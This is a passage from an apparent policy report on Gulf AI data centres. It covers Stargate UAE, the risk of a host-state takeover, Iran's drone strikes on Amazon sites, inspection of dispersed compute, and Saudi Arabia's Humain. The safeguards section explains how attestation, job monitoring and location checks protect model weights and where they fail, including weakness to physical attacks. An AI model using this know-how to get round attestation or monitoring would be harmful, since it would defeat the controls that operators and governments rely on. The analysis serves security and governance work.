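The UAE government could ask for more of the cluster when contracts come up for renewal, or require a larger share in return for land and power for the next phase. It may therefore never need to seize or steal anything. A fifth of the finished cluster would be enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in 36 days.

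Gulf states have taken control of foreign-owned assets before, in their oil industries. In 1973 Saudi Arabia acquired 25% of Aramco, which American companies then owned, and by 1980 it had bought the rest. Abu Dhabi took 60% of its main oil concessions in 1974. Both governments paid compensation, and foreign companies stayed on as partners, contractors or buyers. Neither government lost access to foreign engineers or American protection.

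The economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company builds a mine or an oilfield, it can demand good terms because the host wants the investment. Once the company has spent the money, it cannot move the project elsewhere, and the host can demand better terms. A data centre fits the pattern less well because its chips need replacing every few years, while an oilfield produces for decades. Each purchase of new chips gives the foreign supplier a chance to bargain again. The UAE's position would be strongest soon after a large delivery and weaken as the chips aged.

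Host governments also have ordinary legal powers. Brookings notes that they may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. In a diplomatic dispute, the UAE could delay permits or order the operator to serve ministries first. Brookings's main concern is that if a large part of American AI computing moves abroad, host states could influence American decisions and the United States might have to promise to defend them.

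One gigawatt gives the UAE only modest leverage of this kind. It equals about 7% of US AI computing capacity at the start of 2026. Epoch AI projects that the New Mexico site alone will have two and a half times as much computing power by late 2028. OpenAI could lose the Abu Dhabi site and still train its models, though service to customers in the region would suffer. The full 5 GW would be harder to replace, since CEPA calculates that it could power 2.5 million Blackwell chips.

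### The safeguards and how well they would work

Having American companies operate the cluster is the best safeguard against a quiet takeover. If OpenAI and Oracle staff run it, they will notice anyone else's training job, and in a slow legal dispute they can delete the weights before they lose control of the machines. American operation offers much less protection against a police raid without warning. It also does little about renegotiation, because the operator would have agreed by contract to give up capacity.

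Monitoring has a similar limit. G42 is testing a system to track every job on American chips, which could reveal an unauthorised training run, but a government that had seized the site could switch the system off. Losing the signal would itself warn foreign governments, which would then have some months to respond before the new model was ready.

A location check would not detect a takeover by the host, because the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, where they are supposed to be. In such a check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server. This is useful against smuggling, which the Chip Security Act is meant to stop.

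Remote attestation lets a company confirm from a distance what software a machine is running. The manufacturer places a secret key in each chip. When the machine starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of its software and signs it with that key. A server elsewhere, for example in California, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. The server sends a second key only if both are correct, and that key decrypts the model's weights inside protected memory. Someone who took the disks would have only encrypted files.

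Nvidia's recent chips support attestation, the most promising defence against copying the weights, but it is weaker when the attacker owns the building. In October 2025 university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the keys used to prove that its main processor is genuine, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A government has far more money and time. Attestation also protects only the weights, so a state that wanted the chips could erase the American software and install its own.

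Preventing a host from using computers it has taken over would require chips that stop working without regular permission from their maker. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no such kill switch and that it opposes adding one. The UAE is also unlikely to welcome one, since Washington could then shut down the computers that UAE ministries use.

Cutting off supplies would certainly hurt a host that took over the computers, but the effect would be slow. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued that Washington should attach conditions to further sales, but a cut-off does not stop chips that have already arrived. In 2022 Russia kept more than 400 aircraft that its airlines had leased from foreign companies, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts. Many of those planes were still flying several years later with parts from other aircraft and from middlemen.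 An AI training run needs only a few months, so a host could finish one before a lack of supplies stopped the computers.

The most powerful deterrent is the risk of losing American protection. The Straits Times reported that the Stargate site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. The UAE therefore has strong reasons not to seize computers from a country that helps defend it. A seizure would also put at risk the more than $1 trillion that Emiratis have invested in the United States. Washington and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russian reserves in 2022, so the UAE would have to take that risk seriously.

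These deterrents work best while relations are good, when a takeover is least likely. If Washington had already cut off chips, withdrawn its troops or frozen Emirati assets, the UAE would have much less to lose. Preventing a takeover would then depend mostly on the safeguards built into the machines, which are weaker than the deterrents.

Few of these protections are known to be compulsory now that G42 can buy chips without a licence. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the Gulf deals need formal oversight and a common framework. OpenAI has its own reasons to protect its weights, but less reason to care what happens to G42's chips after its lease ends.

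### Why it matters who owns the chips

If Oracle owned the chips in Abu Dhabi, as it does in New Mexico, the UAE would have to expropriate an American company to use them. Washington would probably treat that as a hostile act. Oracle could also decide how to configure the machines, refuse to install more of them, and take them out of the country when the contract ended.

If Epoch AI is right that G42 owns the chips, the UAE could take control without seizing anything, by ending OpenAI's lease or letting it expire. OpenAI might sue for breach of contract. The July export rule would not prevent the takeover, at least until G42's approval expires in April 2027, so a large Emirati training run on G42's own chips would apparently be legal today.

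American investors may buy a majority of G42 before the April deadline. The company would then answer to American shareholders and be more exposed to American law, which would make the two cases formally more alike. But its data centres and many of its staff would still be in Abu Dhabi, under the authority of a government whose national security adviser founded the company.

Ownership matters mainly for how far the UAE could go without an open confrontation. It makes less difference in a confrontation, because soldiers can seize Oracle's chips as easily as G42's, and both need the same software and engineers.

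### Whether hosting gives the UAE a latent capability

The risk may grow over time. By 2028 the UAE could have two million working H100-equivalents and a team that has trained several models from scratch. If it then decided to leave a restraint agreement, it could attempt a training run larger than Grok 4's within months. Even if the UAE had no such plan at the start, a later government could make that choice, as could the same government after a quarrel with Washington.

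The opposing case is that a takeover would destroy most of what the UAE stood to gain from it. The UAE would get one model, perhaps somewhat behind the best, and then lose its supply of chips, its access to American models and possibly American protection. Because the leading developers' training compute is growing fourfold a year, that model would be far behind within two years. A takeover would also cause serious disruption at home, and more of it as the government came to rely on American models. G42's subsidiary Inception42 has a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to the country's government, businesses and schools, according to Stanciuc. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models.

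The UAE also has little reason to seize the computers while it can buy chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW at $7.6 billion, which MGX's first fund could cover six times over. As long as the United States sells chips to Emirati ministries and G42 without requiring licences, buying openly is cheaper and safer than a takeover.

The opposing case is stronger under present conditions, but it depends on the United States continuing to sell chips to the UAE and protect it, and on frontier AI continuing to improve. A restraint agreement that held the leading countries at a fixed level of capability would remove the second condition, because a model that slightly exceeded the limit might remain the best in the world for years. Breakout would then be more valuable, and a host with two million H100-equivalents would be better placed to attempt it than almost any other state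 outside the United States and China. Negotiators would have to plan for the Abu Dhabi campus even if the UAE has no wish to misuse it today.

The concept of nuclear latency partly fits Stargate UAE, though the site is more like a foreign-supplied power reactor than an enrichment plant. Russia built Iran's reactor at Bushehr, supplies its fuel and takes back the spent fuel, so the plant gives Iran little help towards a bomb. American operators and encrypted weights could limit the UAE in a similar way, although chips, unlike a reactor, keep working without regular deliveries.

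The nuclear comparison fails on measurement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors can estimate how long a state would need to produce it. AI has no such quantity, because the compute needed for a given capability falls as methods improve. Inspectors can also test a uranium sample to learn how far it has been enriched, but they cannot tell from examining a chip whether it trained a forbidden model or answered customers' questions.

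Weapons material is also hard to copy and keeps its value. A state that diverts enough plutonium for one bomb can build only one, but it will still have the plutonium in ten years. Stolen model weights can run on thousands of machines at once, but they lose much of their advantage when a better model appears. The fastest form of breakout is for the host to copy a tenant's model and leave the cluster untouched. Counting and guarding the chips, the closest equivalent to nuclear inspection, would therefore do little to prevent it.

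## Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres and the redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

Iran has attacked data centres in the Gulf several times since the war began in February 2026. The attacks put some of Amazon's computers out of action for more than six months, and Emirati officials are reportedly rethinking the plan for a single 5 GW campus. Host states now have a reason to ask for protection as well as rent, and to hide computers that inspectors would need to count under a restraint agreement.

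### The strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud computing provider. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The explosions damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage.

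AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres with their own power and cooling, so that customers can carry on if one zone fails. Amazon had planned for one site failing at a time, but an enemy can choose to hit several, and Iran knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports disruption at three large Emirati banks and at Careem, a taxi and delivery service.

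Repairs have been slow. Amazon waived its customers' charges for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million (*Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers*, 2026). On 30 April it said that restoring service would take several more months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). In mid-September it gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones. By then the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Most customers had moved elsewhere using backups or data they could still reach.

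Later attacks probably caused some of the damage in Bahrain. Iran reportedly hit an Amazon site there again at the start of April (Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*). A ceasefire began on 8 April, but in July Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. Iran's stated reason was the American bombing of a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin (Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*). Independent satellite images showed damage at two Amazon sites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The images support the claim of a strike but do not prove that the missiles destroyed either site.

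Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supports the American military. The Pentagon does run some of its work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Nobody has shown that the strikes interrupted this work. An American Air Force contractor said the military keeps its classified work in facilities inside the United States, though the damaged sites may have held some contractors' data. Iran's reasoning would make almost any large American cloud company a target.

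### The threat to Stargate UAE

On 3 April a general in the Revolutionary Guards, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE, the OpenAI cluster near the city of Abu Dhabi. The caption read, "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The Next Web (2026) reported that Iran would strike if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, as it had threatened to do. A few days earlier the Guards had named 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets.

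Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) took the video seriously because the Guards had already bombed commercial data centres. But official statements from both sides were unreliable. When Iran claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai, the emirate's media office called it fake news, then reported an incident a day later (w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*).

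The threat also covered energy and technology companies in the region with American shareholders. Khazna, which is developing the Stargate site, already has one. G42 would have many more if it met Washington's April 2027 deadline to become an American company. That change of ownership would secure its chips, but it would also place G42 more clearly among the companies Iran has threatened.

### The plan to disperse the campus

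In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. Four of them said the campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. The first gigawatt of capacity would stay where it is, with added protection.

Officials were considering putting some of the other buildings underground. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might be stored inside mountains, such as those in the northern and eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. The redesign included interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam their electronics. It was also likely to include blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

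Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under "continuous review", which neither confirms nor denies the report. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) repeated the Reuters account three days later without independent confirmation. No such confirmation or denial appears to have followed by early December. The number of sources, who included an American official and a Western diplomat, makes it likely that officials were seriously discussing dispersal, but does not show that they have decided on it.

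Dispersing the campus would stop one attack from disabling all 5 GW, but Amazon's sites in the UAE were already separate and Iran hit two of them. Dispersal would also make air defence harder, because one battery of interceptors can cover a compact campus, while ten distant sites may need ten batteries.

Burial protects the servers better than the equipment that keeps them running. A data centre that uses 200 MW must get rid of 200 MW of heat, and much of the cooling plant has to sit in the open air. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, pointed out that losing some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. Power lines and substations are exposed too. Brookings therefore doubts that hardening can reliably protect against sustained swarms of cheap drones.

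Even good air defences may not be enough. If they stop 95% of drones and Iran sends 20 at one site, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they stop 99%, the chance is still 18%, and Iran can attack again the following night.

The supply of interceptors is a further limit. By 10 May the UAE had shot down 551 ballistic missiles and more than 2,200 drones. The American manufacturer of the most widely used Patriot interceptor delivered only about 600 in 2025, and crews often fire two at each missile. An interceptor costs roughly $4 million, which is little compared with a cluster worth tens of billions, so the UAE would have more trouble getting enough interceptors than paying for them, because the United States and its other allies would want them too.

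### What the attacks did to the hosting business

Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for states that had long presented themselves as safe havens. Data centres are unusually exposed to the loss of that reputation because so much of their value is concentrated in one place.

Insurance could become a large part of the cost. Ordinary commercial property policies exclude war damage, so the owner has to buy separate cover or bear the risk. Premiums for Gulf data centres are not public, but even a small increase could cancel the savings from cheaper electricity. A 1 GW cluster running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. If Gulf electricity were 3 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than American electricity, the cluster would save about $263 million a year. Epoch AI puts the cost of Stargate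 UAE at $37.9 billion, so an extra annual premium of 0.7% of that cost would cancel the saving.

Companies have so far given few signs of leaving. In the second week of the war, the consultancy DGA Group expected American-led investment to hold up over the long term (*Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers*, 2026). Speakers at a forum in June said much the same (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). In October, Nvidia executive Ruth Berry said that AI plans in the Middle East "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Nvidia sells the chips for these projects, so it has a commercial reason not to announce a retreat.

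Oracle's expansion is better evidence because it involves spending money. *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in late October that the company was expanding in both countries but was wary of revealing the locations.

Opposition to data centres in the United States helps explain why companies have stayed in the Gulf. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Some counties have imposed moratoriums. Grid connections are also slow in many places, and American utilities import most of their large transformers. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that such limits make the Gulf states increasingly indispensable to the growth of AI.

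Calling the Gulf "indispensable" overstates its importance. Brookings notes that the United States still connects new data centres to power faster than most countries, and a company that cannot build in Virginia can look at Texas, Canada or Norway before Abu Dhabi. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants governments to keep most AI computing in democratic countries, partly by speeding up permits and grid connections. If governments succeed, the Gulf will have less to offer in return for the added risk.

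The war probably affects what companies put in the Gulf more than whether they build there. If a strike disables a data centre that answers users' questions, the operator can send the traffic elsewhere, though replies would be slower. A training run is harder to move. A developer can protect the work by copying the half-trained model abroad every few hours, but it would still lose the chips, and replacing them might take months. This gives American laboratories another reason to keep their most valuable training at home, though none appears to have announced such a policy because of the war.

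Even nearby customers depend on vulnerable cables. Seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement, an ally of Iran, has renewed its threats. Damage there could cut off much of the traffic between Gulf data centres and Europe without any attack on the data centres themselves.

### Why hosts will ask for security guarantees

American bases did not keep the UAE out of the war. Iran attacked its Gulf neighbours because they host American forces, and it gave a similar justification for striking Amazon's data centres. American tenants may make Washington more willing to defend a site, but they also give Iran a reason to hit it. Rent does not compensate the host state for that risk if one night of strikes can destroy more than the rent is worth.

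A Gulf state that hosts data centres would want the United States to promise to defend it. In September 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that treats an armed attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to American security. A similar order for the UAE could cover data centres explicitly. But a later president could revoke it, and it would not in itself provide interceptors. The UAE would probably want a treaty or a guaranteed place in the queue for air defence equipment.

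This demand is both an opportunity and an added burden for a restraint agreement. The United States could offer protection that China would find hard to match, and a state that depends on American air defence has more to lose by breaking its commitments. But Congress might approve an AI agreement and still refuse to defend Abu Dhabi. The agreement would then offer only access and money, which are worth less to a host than they were before the war.

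Negotiators could also seek an agreement not to attack data centres. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the sites every January. Data centres are harder to protect this way because the same building may serve a bank and an army. Iran would be unlikely to spare a site it believed was being used to choose targets for American bombers, so the agreement would have to keep military work out of the protected buildings and include a way to verify this.

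### Counting dispersed and buried computers

Inspectors can monitor a single campus easily because they can watch its construction by satellite, estimate its computing power from the cooling equipment, and station staff at one gate. Dispersing the data centres means staffing more sites, and burying them hides most of what a satellite can see.

Large underground data centres would still be much easier to find than a buried enrichment plant. Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain, and a plant of that size needs a few megawatts at most, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 140 MW. The cluster's power lines and waste heat would be hard to hide. Observers could use them to estimate roughly how much electricity the site used, but not to tell which chips were inside or what they were doing.

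Medium-sized sites are a bigger problem. Ten 20 MW data centres would look unremarkable, since the UAE already has about 414 MW of capacity. Together they would hold 80,000 Blackwell chips at 2.5 kilowatts each, equivalent to 200,000 H100s. If fast fibre linked them, they could match Grok 4's training compute in about ten weeks. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, and a signal crosses the UAE in a couple of milliseconds, so distance would not prevent this. Inspectors would have to treat linked sites as one cluster and check the network between them as well as the buildings.

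The war also gives the UAE a legitimate reason for secrecy. Iran could use the information inspectors need to count chips to aim its missiles, and an international inspectorate might employ Iranians or leak. The mountain sites would be the hardest to inspect because they would hold military data. A government planning to break out could make the same arguments, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether security was its real motive.

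Inspectors could start from Nvidia's records of how many chips it ships and ask the UAE to account for each one without publishing any addresses. This would work only if the agreement covered every important supplier and required the records, since G42 and Emirati ministries can now buy American chips without individual licences. Chips inside a mountain could also report over a secure network. Inspectors would still need to visit occasionally to confirm that the chips were in the declared locations and running the declared software.

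### Whether the war strengthened the case for independence

The war gave the UAE good reasons to control more of its own AI. Services at Emirati banks failed when Amazon's data centres did. A ministry that relies on a model hosted abroad could lose access to it if cables broke. Sharing a building with an American military contractor would also expose a ministry to the risk of attack. Storing military data inside mountains would be consistent with the government wanting some systems to keep working whatever happens to its foreign suppliers.

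But the government could get most of that security without a frontier model. It could keep copies of K2 Horizon, or of a better Chinese model, on servers in several bunkers for a few hundred thousand dollars each.

An independent frontier programme looks less attractive than it did before the war. It would need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to run together for months within range of Iranian missiles, with their cooling and power equipment exposed. Foreign engineers would have to stay through the attacks. The UAE would also need American interceptors to protect the site, so it would still depend on Washington even if it no longer needed OpenAI. Washington could withhold both the interceptors and the next generation of chips if it opposed the programme.

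The argument could reverse if the UAE decided that American protection had failed. The UAE intercepted most of what Iran fired, but it still lost data centres in a war that the United States and Israel had started. It might then want its own AI for air defence, cyber operations and intelligence, and might resist any agreement that limited those uses. Buried and dispersed data centres would suit a host worried about further attacks as well as a state preparing to act alone, so the reported redesign does not show which lesson Abu Dhabi has drawn.

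## Humain and Saudi Arabia's attempt to be host, investor and developer

Saudi Arabia has put most of its AI effort into one company, Humain, which builds data centres, rents out computing power, develops models and invests in other AI companies. Abu Dhabi divides the same work among G42, Khazna, MBZUAI and MGX. Humain has announced far more computing capacity than it has installed, and most of its work is closer to that of a data-centre operator than a frontier AI developer.

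### How Humain came about

PIF launched Humain on 12 May 2025, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both PIF and Humain. The launch statement, which OMalia (2025) circulated for PIF's American public relations firm, described Humain as a single company that would streamline the kingdom's various data centre projects, buy hardware and invest in AI. According to the statement, PIF works with foreign companies partly to "transfer the technology and knowledge" that Saudi industries need.

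HUMAIN (2026) lists four lines of business: data centres, cloud computing, AI models, and applications for companies and governments. The main application is Humain One, software for building and managing AI agents, which Humain sells through Amazon's cloud marketplace.

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran the technology arm of the state oil company Aramco. In October 2025 he repeated Humain's aim of becoming the third-largest provider of AI infrastructure, after the United States and China, according to Dawn's *Saudi Arabia stakes $1tr on AI ambitions*. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, put the target at 6% of the world's AI computing by 2034.

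Humain's building plans may not be large enough to give it 6% of the world's AI computing capacity. It wants just over 6 GW by 2034, which would be 6% only if the world total were no more than about 100 GW by then. The AI Futures Project's estimate implies that the world already had about 20 GW at the start of 2026. If that doubled every two years, it would reach 320 GW by 2034, and Humain's share would be about 2%.

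### What Humain has announced and what it has built

Humain and its partners made their biggest promises on 19 November 2025, at an investment forum in Washington. Humain said it would acquire up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, for sites in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) announced a plan for up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh, some of them Amazon's own. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to a site of at least 500 MW, its first large one outside the United States.

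| Plan | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW each in Riyadh and Dammam by early 2026 | 2025 | Some chips in use, total capacity undisclosed |
| Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in three years | November 2025 | American approval for up to 35,000 |
| 500 MW site for xAI | November 2025 | No public sign of operation |
| Up to 150,000 chips with Amazon | November 2025 | No public sign of operation |
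| 200 MW of Qualcomm chips in 2026 | October 2025 | First phase of 1,024 chips |
| 1 GW of AMD chips by 2030 | 2025 | First system in use, up to 250 MW more from 2027 |
| About 27,000 Nvidia chips, using 84 MW | October 2026 | 14 MW due to begin by the end of the year, 70 MW due in mid-2027 |
| 1.9 GW in total by 2030, later 3 GW | 2025 and November 2026 | 467 MW in the whole country in early 2026, including ordinary cloud computing |

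These plans overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. In May 2025 NVIDIA said Humain's first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips. Six months later, *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA* said those chips would go to the first xAI cluster. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) pointed out that Humain has not said whether the 84 MW counts towards its older targets.

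Delivery has been slower than the announcements implied. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* reported that the Riyadh and Dammam sites would open early in 2026. Humain's first Nvidia chips arrived at the end of December 2025 (Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025)), but it did not launch a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips until around the start of September 2026. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* reported that customers were already using more than 90% of the service's capacity. One customer, the Ministry of Commerce, uses it for fraud detection and business registration. High use is a good sign for Humain, but it is weak evidence of demand for several gigawatts unless we know the size of the cluster.

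Humain also opened its first AMD system that week, in a joint venture with AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco (Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026)). The Qualcomm project has the widest gap between plan and delivery. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators* describes the first phase of a data centre meant to reach 200 MW in 2026. Each chip draws at most about 150 watts, so the 1,024 chips in the first phase need roughly a thousandth of that power.

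The October 2026 plan is more believable because it is small and has dates. It starts with about 6,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and adds about 21,000 of the company's next-generation Vera Rubin chips in 2027. An unnamed American customer would take 50 of the plan's 84 MW, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), and the Vera Rubin part still depends on final agreements.

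Humain and the developer DataVolt have started building the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW data centre campus at Oxagon, the industrial district of the planned city of Neom on the Red Sea coast (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)). The Dutch cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW of Humain's capacity there, which should begin opening in late 2027 (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)). Oxagon is more than 1,000 kilometres from Iran, much farther than Abu Dhabi is, but still within range of Iranian missiles.

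If Humain installed all 84 MW of Nvidia chips and 250 MW of AMD chips on time, it would have added about a ninth of its 3 GW target. It would then have about three years to add most of the rest.

### ALLaM and the model from MiniMax

The Saudi government's data and AI authority, SDAIA, described the first ALLaM models in 2024. It trained a version with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 5.2 trillion tokens, 4 trillion of them English, and built larger versions by adding Arabic to Meta's Llama 2. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than Falcon 40B.

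In August 2025 Humain released a chatbot based on a 34-billion-parameter ALLaM. Humain has not published enough about the model's training to estimate the compute, but if it was trained on the same 5.2 trillion tokens, it took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of what K2-V2 used. Kahn reported that the chatbot's developers designed it to outperform rivals in Arabic and to avoid culturally and politically sensitive topics. PIF and Aramco call ALLaM one of the most powerful Arabic models, but a model of this size from 2025 is far below the overall frontier of late 2026.

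At a technology fair in Riyadh in September 2026, Humain presented humain-m3, an Arabic model with 428 billion parameters that it had commissioned from the Shanghai-based developer MiniMax. Middle East AI News (2026) reported that the model was trained on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic and had the highest average score of the models compared on seven public Arabic tests. Humain plans to publish the weights after more safety work. The name follows MiniMax's own M series, which suggests that humain-m3 is more an Arabic version of a Chinese model than a new Saudi design.

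Amin explained that Arabic remains "significantly underrepresented at the frontier of artificial intelligence" (GDN Online). Humain could fix that by commissioning a model, and it will be able to run humain-m3 even if foreign suppliers cut it off. But MiniMax probably kept much of the experience gained from training the model, the kind MBZUAI's team got from K2 Horizon.

Humain probably made this choice because it lacked a team that could build a large model quickly, or did not think one was worth the wait. A shortage of chips or money doesn't fully explain the choice, because the 6,000 Blackwell chips in the October plan could repeat the training of K2-V2 in about ten days, at a rental cost of less than $10 million.

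### Why Saudi Arabia chose Grok as well

Under the November 2025 agreement, Humain will deploy xAI's Grok models across Saudi Arabia as a "unified national AI layer" for government and business, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. The choice makes sense if the government wants capable AI soon, though it is odd if the aim is to run the state on Saudi models. ALLaM can answer questions in Arabic and respect local sensitivities, but Grok was near the frontier in coding, science and general reasoning, and Humain would have needed years to match it.

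Under the agreement, xAI gained a national market for Grok and a site with cheap power. In return, Humain, which later invested $3 billion in xAI, gained a well-known tenant for its data centre. The agreement also made Saudi ministries potential customers for that data centre.

Humain is not relying on Grok alone. Amin has described a platform that would send each task to whichever company's model suits it best, because the kingdom has no single system for reaching frontier models (Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN building national AI orchestration platform*). *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (Le Maistre, 2026) reported that Humain also announced agreements with Microsoft and the French developer Mistral in the summer of 2026. With American, French and Chinese models available, Humain could lose any one supplier and still serve its customers, which gives Saudi Arabia some protection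 without the expense of a frontier programme.

### The search for a Saudi frontier plan

The agreement with Mistral comes closest to a plan for a Saudi frontier model. Mistral said the two companies would work first on cybersecurity and voice, and also planned to develop "frontier models". Companies use the term loosely, and Humain applied it to its Arabic model from MiniMax. Mistral is not among the leading developers, so a joint model would probably be a good regional product. No Saudi body appears to have published a budget, a date or a compute target for a model that would compete with the best American ones.

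Frontier training could still take place in Saudi Arabia, because Humain's partners intend the xAI site to be used for training future versions of Grok. The first 18,000 GB300s have about as much computing power as 45,000 H100s and would need more than ten months to repeat Grok 4's training. A full 500 MW of the same chips could do it in about a month. A model trained there would belong to xAI, and the Saudi government would face the same obstacles to taking it over as the UAE would at Stargate.

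### Who pays for Humain

PIF has funded most of Humain's growth but now has less money to spare. A debt adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*, that PIF has explicitly asked its companies to rely less on state money. The OECD's *HumAIn* (2026), an entry supplied by the Saudi government, says PIF has allocated more than $40 billion to AI ventures, but that figure includes other companies and doesn't show how quickly the money arrives.

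Amin wants to list Humain's shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Preparations had begun by September 2026, but the listing had no definite timetable or size (Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026)). Humain is also seeking $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data centre fund.

So far the new money has come from elsewhere in the Saudi state. In November Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51%. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco is also contributing computing and other digital assets. The government and PIF own more than 95% of Aramco, so the deal eases the pressure on PIF's budget but brings in hardly any outside capital.

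A few days later the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, the first loans under a January framework worth up to $1.2 billion (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). Of this, $293 million is for chips using about 25 MW and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The company concludes that Saudi Arabia has a greater shortage of grid connections than of chips. A simpler explanation for funding the grid now is that power lines take longer to build. Either way, the grid loan helps Humain attract tenants who bring their own chips.

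The 3 GW target would cost about $114 billion at $37.9 billion per gigawatt, Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE. Aramco's cash, the loans and the proposed data centre fund total $5.8 billion, about 5% of that.

Humain can spend less by having its tenants supply the chips. Its tender for a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh has an estimated value of $1 billion (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)), or about $10 million per megawatt for engineering and construction. A complete site with chips costs nearly four times as much. Tighter funding strengthens the case for this approach, but owning only the building would give Humain much less latent capability as a developer than owning the chips.

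A share sale would also discourage Humain from training frontier models. Outside shareholders would expect rent and software revenue, and Amin would struggle to justify spending $1 billion on a training run that might produce a model already behind the leaders'.

Mohammed Soliman gave Hancock another reason for Humain to seek outside investors. He thinks the company is preparing for a deal like G42's, in which American ownership helps secure American chips. The planned New York listing fits this explanation, but the sale to Aramco does not, because it leaves Humain almost entirely Saudi-owned.

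### The condition on Humain's investments

Humain plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion to invest in AI companies worldwide. Amin says the fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to place staff in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," he told Hancock. Soliman described the approach as industrial policy in the form of a venture fund.

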